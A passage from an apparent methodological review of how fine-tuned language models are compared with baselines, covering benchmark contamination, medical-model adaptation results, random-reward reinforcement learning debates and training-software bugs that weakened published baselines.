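The fine-tuning data may have been a poor match for the last two benchmarks. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the newer models' lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. On MATH Level 5, the newer models may simply be better.

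All of these leads are between models that used equal computing power. A newer model that used far more can still be much better than an older one after the adjustment. But the adjustment does change which models look best. It moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one by 16.

### Performance as released, or potential after training

The main objection to the adjustment is that it measures what a model could do after more training, while most people use a model without training it further. If a newer model answers multiple-choice questions better on the day of its release, the score claim is true, and so is the task claim for users who need such questions answered. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that they tested the kind of model that developers generally adapt before anyone uses it. This reply is weaker for a finished fine-tuned model, which has already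 been adapted through fine-tuning.

The adjustment also changes what the comparison tests. If a team's contribution is a set of worked arithmetic problems, fine-tuning the baseline on other arithmetic problems gives it much of the benefit the team wants credit for. The comparison then tests whether the team's problems are better than the alternatives, not whether training on such problems helps. Both are reasonable tests, but the team should state which one it ran.

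The answer may also depend on which training dataset is chosen. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose instead to apply reinforcement learning with one solved example, then continue it on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding the model when it agrees with its most frequent answer. Changing the solved example moved the score by less than a point. Models trained on half of the MATH500 questions scored almost the same on both halves, so they had not merely adapted to the particular questions.

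Fine-tuned versions of the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had published scores averaging 27 points higher than the base model's. After Wang and Heckel applied their adjustment to all the models, the gap nearly vanished, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead. Some published base scores are poor measures of a model's ability. One Llama model scored 0.6% on MATH500 in published results, against 50.0% for a fine-tuned version, but after the adjustment the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%.

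Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the 27 points suggest. The original scores came from different papers, while the adjusted ones came from a single evaluation setup that limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length. The adjusted base model had also been through reinforcement learning of its own, so it was no longer the base model as released, and the results do not show that the fine-tuned models were no better than that original. They do show that a form of training that takes little compute can produce most of the gain, a serious problem for a paper that credits an elaborate recipe.

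### Medical models against their own base models

The most informative comparison for a fine-tuned model is often with its own base model. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models. The models in each pair had the same architecture and size, and differed only in the extra medical training. Both models answered multiple-choice questions from 13 medical datasets.

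Scores can depend on trivial details of the prompt, so the researchers chose a prompt separately for each model. They tried 11 formats with 10 sets of three solved examples and kept the combination that scored best on separate validation questions. Like Šuppa and Kopčan, they resampled the test questions to allow for chance. They counted a win or loss only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

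The medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Without solved examples in the prompt, they won 9.4%. When the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any higher score as a win, that figure rose to 70.5%. The choice of prompt and the rule for counting wins could therefore reverse the conclusion about whether medical training helped.

One likely reason for the poor results is that the extra data repeated text the models had already been trained on. For nearly all of these medical models, the extra data came mainly from PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and the public text collections that developers use for general models often include PubMed.

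In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) extended the study to ten language models and to questions about real clinical notes. They also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same task data, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend. The medical models then won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, but their average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

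Fine-tuning both models the same way can reveal an advantage as well as remove one. The medical model BioMedGPT-LM-7B scored lower than its base model on 12 of the 13 knowledge datasets when both had three solved examples in the prompt. After both had the same fine-tuning, it scored higher on three of the four datasets large enough to train on. Its medical training had apparently taught it something that prompting alone did not bring out.

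### Medical fine-tunes since then

These results concern models from 2023 and 2024, and later results are more varied. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports large improvements on German medical benchmarks after 7-billion-parameter models were trained further on German medical text. The models based on Qwen2.5 won about 3.5 times as many head-to-head comparisons with Mistral-Small-24B, a much larger general model, as before. They also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. German medical text may have helped more than PubMed because the base models had seen less of it.

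*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, suggests that head-to-head wins can overstate what a model has learned. The study followed eight Qwen models through training on German medical text, using a language model to compare their answers with those of the original models. The resulting preference scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. The judge's ratings for clarity and engagement levelled off early, but those for factual accuracy kept rising.

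The difference in speed is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06, six models). The HealthBench result is more telling. Only two of the eight models scored higher than the models they started from on 180 HealthBench conversations, most of them machine-translated into German. A paper that reported only preference scores would have shown a gain for all eight.

Medical training can also make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical did worse than its general-purpose counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms.

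Medical training may help a model less when the model can consult source material. *MedMeta* (2026) compared Google's medical model MedGemma with the general-purpose Gemma on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. When both models could consult source material, neither human experts nor language-model judges found a significant difference. When the models worked from memory, the language-model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. A team that tested only from memory could report a real gain that would mostly disappear for a doctor whose software looks up the studies.

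## Test questions seen in training, and results on fresh tests

Contamination lets a model answer some test questions from memory, which can undermine both the task claim and the method claim. In the sum for D, K is positive if the new system gained more from having seen test questions than the baseline did, and negative if it gained less.

A small amount of contamination is enough to produce a typical lead. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing models that outsiders can query but not inspect, found that leaking a question into training raised accuracy on the leaked wording by 25 points compared with control questions. In the invented example, the new model led by 3 points on 400 questions. If 48 of those questions (12%) had been in its training data and the leak had the same effect, contamination would account for the whole lead, since 12% of 25 points is 3 points.

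### Degrees of contamination

Training data can overlap with a test to different degrees. It may contain:

- exact copies of test questions, perhaps with different formatting;
- paraphrases, which ask for the same thing in other words or with other names;
- translations of test questions;
- questions from the same source, such as one textbook or one puzzle generator, which share the test's structure without repeating its questions.

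Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared runs of words. A common version, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, looks for runs of 13:

1. Put the test questions and the training text into the same form, for example by removing capitals and punctuation.
2. List every run of 13 consecutive words in each test question. A question of n words has n − 12 runs.
3. Search the training text for each run.
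4. If any run appears there, flag the question, and remove either the training text or the test question.

This check finds exact copies easily but can miss copies with small changes. One GSM8K question asks how many pages James writes in a year if he regularly sends letters to two friends. It is 20 words long, so it contains eight runs of 13 words, all of which include "friends". Replacing "friends" with "cousins" removes every match, though the answer is the same. The check misses translations too, because they share almost no words with the original. It can also wrongly flag different questions that share a stock phrase or a standard instruction.

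*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such checks miss. The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test questions, which are training examples that could teach a model to solve a test question, however they are worded. Software picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

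They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The 13-word check would have removed 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates and 6.1% of the Codeforces ones. Seven methods combined would have removed only 0.6% and 10.9%. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, which may have removed the easiest duplicates to catch.

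The definition is broad, however. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this. Any large collection of Python code would contain one, and a programmer who had learned the technique from a textbook would not be cheating. In cases like this, contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary practice on the task.

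### When the fine-tuning data contain the test

Contamination can distort a fine-tuning result if the fine-tuning data includes test questions or if the base model already learned them in its earlier training. In the second case, fine-tuning may only help the model recall them.

The Greek reasoning study had the former problem in its logic test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that 175 of its 450 questions shared a 13-word run with their training pool, while their maths and commonsense questions had no matches. Both the logic test and some of the training examples came from ProofWriter, a collection of puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The script that built the test checked other sources for overlap but skipped ProofWriter, because its authors assumed nobody had trained on it. Of the 1,326 questions in the full pool, 782 were contaminated.

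Removing the contaminated questions changed the models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points. Because the changes were so uneven, comparisons between models on the original test could have been badly wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the unevenness to some models having memorised more than others. That is probably part of the cause, but removing questions also changed the test. Many of the models favoured "true" or "unknown" whatever the puzzle, and such a model's score can shift when the mix of questions changes.

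They also checked the English originals of their training questions against their two English test sets and found no matches. They acknowledge that none of these checks would detect paraphrases.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested how far training on test questions can raise a score. They fine-tuned small, old language models on the public test questions of HELM-lite, a group of ten benchmarks with a leaderboard at Stanford. They trained each model on nine benchmarks and held back the tenth. The table compares the scores of a 69-million-parameter model with the best scores on the leaderboard in May 2025.

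| Benchmark | Best leaderboard score | Small model | In the small model's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% | Yes |
| MedQA | 86.3% | 86.5% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 98.0% | Yes |
| MATH | 92.0% | 93.5% | Yes |
| OpenBookQA | 97.2% | 0.0% | No |

The small model beat the best score on all nine benchmarks it had trained on. On OpenBookQA, which it had not trained on, it scored lower than random guessing would on multiple-choice questions, so it probably failed to give answers in the required form. The experiment is a worst case, as Hasan and colleagues say, and the model is clearly not a rival to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accidental contamination is harder to spot because the gain is small enough to believe.

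### Gains on questions the model never saw

Spiesberger and colleagues found that dropping contaminated questions and rescoring models on the rest may not be enough to correct the scores. They split several benchmarks in half at random, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on both halves.

On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half of the questions the model had seen in training and the half it hadn't. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed in four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for real training data. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 or 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models.

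These gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so Spiesberger and colleagues call them "shallow generalization", meaning that the model improved on the benchmark but not much on the skill it is meant to test. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the gains themselves. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance, and ARC, their comparison for the logic puzzles, consists of science questions. The training examples also included worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Olmo 3 may have learned a useful way to approach such questions from them.

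How much a model gains from training on test questions also depends on the training method. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models separately on a benchmark's official training questions and on its test questions. They used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on each set. The table gives test scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

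| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 88.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on training questions | 74.0% | 91.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test questions | 74.0% | 91.9% |
| Supervised, on training questions with worked solutions | 42.0% | 75.4% |
| Supervised, on test questions | 64.2% | 79.0% |

Seeing the test questions made almost no difference with reinforcement learning. A model that saw them during supervised fine-tuning scored 22 points higher on MATH than one fine-tuned without them, but still lower than the model with no further training. A contaminated model can therefore score lower than a clean one.

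Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer show whether reinforcement learning has taught a model to generalise, since a model that has seen the test does no better than one that hasn't. Another explanation is that reinforcement learning is a poor way to memorise answers. It tells the model only whether each attempt was right, so a model that never finds the answer to a question learns little from it. On that view, test questions that slip into reinforcement-learning data do less damage than the same questions in supervised data. This would be good news for Olmo 3, because Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word, in its reinforcement-learning data. (The developers have since fixed the error.)

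Qwen2.5 may also have been trained on the MATH questions before the experiment, which would hide any benefit from training on them again. But Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with a Llama model and on medical and logic questions, so earlier exposure to MATH is unlikely to fully explain the small gap.

### When the base model already knows the test

Test questions can also appear in the base model's training data, even when the fine-tuning data contain none. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model does not solve this problem. Both were trained on the same questions, but fine-tuning can change how readily the model recalls the answers.

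In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the Qwen2.5 models had memorised maths test questions. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved these models' maths scores even when the rewards were random, although random rewards helped Llama models little or not at all. Wu and Zhang's team gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

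| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only 60% of each one. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it got 2.0% right. This is strong evidence that Qwen had been trained on MATH-500. The result for Minerva Math, an older test, suggests that models don't always memorize public tests.

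The test is less reliable when models see more of the question, because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, even Llama completed 10% of the questions exactly. A low completion rate also doesn't prove that a model's training data was free of test questions, since the model may have learned a question's content without its wording.

The researchers then built a test that Qwen could not have seen, using a program to generate arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on 700 five-step or ten-step problems, keeping 300 for validation. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model rapidly worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500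 by bringing out answers the model had memorised.

Wu, Wang and colleagues disagree in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They accept that Qwen2.5 has probably seen MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-7B had the same 21.2% completion rate in their test as in the other team's. But they think random rewards help whenever a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the questions. To separate the two explanations, they looked for tasks that models could do well but had not memorised.

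One such task was the Operation part of KOR-Bench, whose questions each define a new mathematical operation and ask the model to apply it. Neither model tested could complete the text of any of these questions exactly, but both often found the right answer when allowed several attempts. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and task | Signs of contamination? | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
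|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Yes | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | No | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Logic | No | 8.0% | 46.4% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | No | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | No | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

Random rewards raised both models' scores on Operation, without any sign of contamination. They did not help on Logic, another part of KOR-Bench, where both models were weak. These results are good evidence that such gains don't require contamination. They also point to a weakness in the arithmetic experiment. Long random calculations differ from MATH-500 in difficulty as well as novelty, so Qwen may have failed to benefit because it was bad at them.

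The pattern is not perfectly regular. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, a set of puzzles it could hardly solve at first. On MATH-500, rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format raised its score to 55.3%, nearly as high as random rewards did. Much of the gain from random rewards on that test may therefore have little to do with either memory or skill.

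Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits both accounts. The training method limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, here to 20% in either direction. If a word already has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect. Averaged over random rewards, training then makes the word more likely. For a word with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, and it can be confident because it remembers an answer or because it can work it out.

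The teams disagree about the cause of the gain, but on either explanation, a paper that fine-tunes Qwen2.5 with a new method and reports a large gain on MATH-500 may have shown only that the method brought out something the model already had. Both teams found that correct rewards produce real improvement on clean tasks, and both recommend testing a method on more than one family of models.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

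Contamination has also affected SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that the leading companies used to compare their newest models. Before releasing it in August 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discarded 68.3% of them as unclear or unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warned that models were likely to be contaminated because the tasks came from public code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for two reasons.

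One was that many of the remaining tasks were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most commonly, the tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct solutions failed.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of the full description and the solution, including line numbers.

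GPT-5 had access to the solutions when it generated its questions, so the questions could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used a second model to check for this. But the announcement gives examples, not the share of tasks each model had memorized, so it doesn't show which of the three benefited most. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which experts reveal a task's description piece by piece and check whether the model's output includes details they have not yet revealed.

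The two problems make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model that remembers the official solution can pass, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it can't. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks. If all of them were impossible without having seen the solution, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6% on the full 500. The best published score was 80.9%, close to the point where the ranking of the leading models would depend on how many solutions they remembered.

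GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had risen over the preceding six months, from 74.9%. In its reasoning on one task, the model mentioned a parameter that the task did not specify and correctly stated which version of the software had introduced it. It may have solved some of the others by luck or good guesses, but such tasks could account for the whole lead of a fine-tuned model that beat a published score by a few points in early 2026.

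OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

### What fresh tests showed before 2025

The most direct way to look for inflated scores is to write new questions of the same kind and retest the models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). As mentioned earlier, scores on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, while the ranking of the models hardly changed.

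Recht and colleagues considered three reasons why scores might fall: researchers might have adjusted their models to suit the old test set over years of reuse, the new images might be harder, or the difference might be chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only about a point. Models with higher original scores lost less. A one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If reuse had been the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest time to adapt to the old test. The researchers could also recover the original scores by keeping only the easiest of their new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

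Even so, the order of the top models changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test scored 82.9%, and the fourth-best scored 82.5%. On the new images both scored 72.2%, but the previously fourth-best model ranked first and the former leader third.

The image models had trained on separate pictures, so this study was about overuse of a test set. Language models, however, can train on the test questions themselves. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new questions written by people in the style of GSM8K.

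To make the new questions as hard as those in GSM8K, the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. When annotators saw four old questions and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old questions and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both tests.

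Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions in GSM1k, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. Several lesser-known models near the top of a popular leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k.

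But a model whose score dropped could still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new questions, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters. A model may also have seen the old questions without showing any drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company filtered the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general and no longer needs the answers it has seen.

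### Fresh tests since 2025

Later researchers have mostly used questions that appear regularly anyway, such as new competition problems and newly reported software bugs. *MathArena* (2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, a US mathematics competition. Many scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected from their 2025 results, probably because the older problems were in their training data. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 points, and the pattern across many models is stronger evidence than any single model's result.

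*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested coding agents on newly reported software faults. The best approach solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of the tasks in the older SWE-bench. The gap may reflect harder tasks as well as contamination. Developers may also have tuned their agents to the 12 projects in SWE-bench, but familiarity with those projects does not explain most of the gap, because agents solved only about 23% of the new tasks from the same projects.

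Other fresh tests preserved at least some of the models' ranking. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compared open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025, and DeepSeek's models led on both. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions of existing benchmarks. Scores fell, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

New questions can also contain material that models saw in training. MathArena found that eight of the AIME 2025 problems had already appeared online in a similar form, though most were easy and did not affect the overall results. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 software projects in RepoBench, a coding benchmark, all created after the tested models' supposed training cutoff. About 15% showed signs of memorisation in each of three models. One project, a collection of Java teaching exercises, had the same name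 and similar content as a project that had been online since 2018. The method flags a project when p is below 0.05, so if it works as intended, chance alone would flag about 5%. Roughly one project in ten, then, probably contains material the models had seen, despite being created after the cutoff.

### Real progress and vanishing leads

A drop in one model's score on a fresh test cannot show whether that test is harder or the old score was inflated. It helps to compare model A's lead over model B on both tests. The amount by which the lead shrinks on the fresh test estimates how much more A gained than B from having seen the old test's questions in training. Suppose A leads B by 80% to 75% on the old test and by 70% to 69% on the fresh one. A's lead shrinks from 5 points to 1, so most of the original lead may have come from contamination. If B had instead scored 65% on the fresh test, the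 lead would still be 5 points, and the comparison would not reveal any inflation that both old scores shared.

Scores on old benchmarks often overstate what models can do, but better models usually remain better on new questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a benchmark built from recent text, also notes in its review of earlier work that contamination does not necessarily change how models rank. Most of these studies compare models of very different ability, and the few points that contamination adds to a score cannot close a 30-point gap.

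Most claims to beat a published score rest on narrow leads, so a few points matter. These claims also often involve a newer base model, whose training data is more likely to include questions from an old test.

The fresh test also has to be large enough. At a score of 75%, the standard error is about 1.2 points on a test with 1,205 questions, such as GSM1k, but about 8 points on the 30 questions of an AIME competition. If a model's lead disappears on a 30-question test, the cause may be chance alone.

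If the baseline is only a published score, the team cannot run that system on fresh questions, but it can run its own fine-tuned model and the base model on them. If fine-tuning raised the score by 10 points on the old test and by 9 on the new one, the training probably taught the model something it can use elsewhere. If the gain falls to 1 point on the new test, fine-tuning mostly helped the model use what it already knew about the old test, or the fine-tuning data included questions from that test. Neither result shows how much the baseline's published score was inflated, so the comparison with the baseline remains uncertain even when the gain over the base model is real.

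## Baselines that were trained badly

The main risk in re-running a baseline is training it badly. Part of the new system's lead then comes from the baseline's poor training, which is the term B in the sum for D.

This can happen without any dishonesty. Researchers try many settings of their own method while they develop it, and may give the baseline a single run with default settings. They may also copy settings that someone chose for a different model. A learning rate that suits one model can be far too low or too high for another. The software may be faulty too, and because most teams train their baselines with the same few free libraries, one fault can weaken the same baseline in many papers at once. (A bad prompt can also lower a baseline's score, but that is a fault in measuring the model, not in training it.)

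### One stage or two

Faulty software and a badly chosen setting both contributed to a dispute about how to teach language models mathematics. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone teaches a model little about problems it never solves.

Since 2025, several teams have proposed mixing the two kinds of training in a single stage:

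- LUFFY has the model make seven attempts at each problem and adds one expert solution as an eighth.
- ReLIFT alternates between the two, and uses supervised fine-tuning for problems the model fails to solve.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it finish.
- SRFT combines both kinds of training in every update, with weights that depend on how uncertain the model is.
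- HPT imitates the expert solution when all the model's attempts at a problem fail, and otherwise uses reinforcement learning.

The teams mostly used the same 46,000 or so expert solutions, written by the model DeepSeek-R1, and reported clear gains. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduced LUFFY and reported that it beat both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on three additional models. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported that Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8% on six maths tests, against 48.2% for the two-stage method and 44.1% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

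In April 2026, researchers in Switzerland showed that such comparisons used a weak baseline. Two bugs in widely used training software had lowered the scores of supervised fine-tuning, and so also those of the two-stage method, which begins with it.

### The gradients that went missing

Training software processes examples in batches. For each batch, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to make to each model parameter. The software's optimizer then changes the parameters.

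A whole batch often needs more memory than a graphics processor has. In a tutorial, Raschka could fine-tune even a small language model, with 560 million parameters, only one example at a time. The usual solution is to accumulate gradients:

1. Split the batch into parts, and compute the gradient for the first part.
2. Compute the gradient for each later part and add it to the total.
3. Pass the total to the optimizer, which updates the model once.

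DeepSpeed, a popular training library, can save more memory by keeping the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory. In that mode, the second step failed because the software copied the first part's gradient to main memory and dropped the rest, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*.

Suppose a team trains on batches of 64 examples and splits each batch into eight equal parts, but the model learns from only one part and ignores the other 56 examples. If the software shuffles the examples before each of three passes through the data, a given example has a (7/8)³, or 67%, chance of never affecting the model. No error message appears, and the model still improves because the examples it does learn from are good.

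An earlier DeepSpeed change, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, was meant to fix how the library added up gradients but introduced this bug. Someone pointed out the problem in a comment on that change long before the bug was fixed.

### An average of averages

The other fault was in OpenRLHF, a library that uses DeepSpeed. When a batch was split across several processors, OpenRLHF computed the average error per token on each one, then averaged those averages. This gives the right result only if every processor has the same number of tokens.

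Suppose one processor has 100 tokens with an average error of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1.0. OpenRLHF would compute

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5,

but the correct average over all 1,000 tokens is

(100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 1.1.

Each token on the first processor counts nine times as much as each token on the second. Worked solutions to maths problems vary greatly in length, so the model learned too much from the shorter shares of each batch and too little from the longer ones. The fix is to divide the total error across all processors by the total number of tokens.

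Fixing both faults raised the average score of supervised fine-tuning from 48.3% to 54.0%, with most of the gain coming from the DeepSpeed fix. The fixed software matched the results of verl, a separately written library. DeepSpeed's developers report a similar check, in which the fixed gradients matched those from training without the memory-saving mode. This agreement is good evidence that the fix is right, because two programs that share no faulty code are unlikely to agree by accident.

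The two faults may not be the whole explanation. The published fine-tuning baseline averages 44.4% on the tests that the Swiss team used to measure the repair, which is 9.6 points below the repaired baseline. The faults account for 5.7 of those points. The rest probably comes from other training settings or from how the teams tested their models.

### Why only the baselines suffered

The faults were in general software for supervised fine-tuning. They did not affect the separate reinforcement-learning code that researchers used to train the mixed methods. LUFFY used OpenRLHF to train its fine-tuned baseline, so that baseline had both faults. Huang and colleagues took their fine-tuning baselines from the LUFFY paper. ReLIFT used another library that depends on DeepSpeed. The Swiss team had to assume that the faults applied to ReLIFT and HPT, because neither had published its full fine-tuning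 setup.

SRFT's team fine-tuned the baseline with a learning rate one-tenth of what the other teams used. This weakened the baseline and made SRFT's gain look larger than it was. SRFT's published average on six maths tests is only one point higher than the Swiss team's result from supervised fine-tuning alone.

Software faults can also harm a new method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists several in reinforcement-learning libraries, including one that never sends the updated model to the program that generates its answers, so the reward never improves. DeepSpeed also averaged gradients across processors incorrectly, which made training depend on how many examples each processor handled at a time.

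Researchers are more likely to find a fault that harms their own method than one that harms a baseline. They look for the reason when a new method doesn't learn, but a baseline score that is a few points too low looks plausible and even welcome, so nobody investigates. Published comparisons would therefore tend to favour new methods over baselines even if faults were equally common in both.

### The corrected results

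The Swiss team retrained models with supervised fine-tuning alone and with both stages. The table compares these results with the published baselines and with the best mixed method on each model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, published baseline | 44.1% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning, corrected | 52.2% | 33.9% |
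| Two stages, published baseline | 48.2% | |
| Two stages, corrected | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| Best mixed method | 53.2% (SRFT) | 21.5% (HPT) |

Prefix-RFT beat the published two-stage baseline by 3.6 points, but its score of 51.8% is 5.2 points below the corrected baseline. It is also slightly below the score from supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

The gap is much wider on Llama, a general model that starts out weaker at mathematics. LUFFY scored 14.4% there, less than half the score of corrected fine-tuning, although the LUFFY paper had reported a win on the same model. The training records suggest that Llama learned little with LUFFY or ReLIFT because most of its attempts earned no reward. With either method, it solved almost none of its practice problems at first and never more than 30%, whereas after supervised fine-tuning it solved about 60% when reinforcement learning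 began.

### The critique by its own standard

This critique of weak baselines is only partly fair to the methods it compares against. For SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT, the Swiss team used published scores, which had been measured with a different prompt format on Llama. The team retrained LUFFY and ReLIFT, but only once each, and both scored below their published averages. The mixed methods are the baselines in this comparison, and they may have received less care than the method the team was defending.

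The corrected two-stage method also had some advantages besides working software. Its second stage used a version of the reinforcement-learning algorithm that included improvements other researchers had made since the original. The full run also used about twice as much computing power as LUFFY, by the team's estimates for each stage.

Neither advantage explains the main result. The team tried a shorter second stage, with a tenth as many steps and a higher learning rate. It used about half as much computing power as LUFFY and scored 55.6%, higher than every mixed method. Corrected fine-tuning alone beat most of the mixed methods on Qwen and all of them on Llama.

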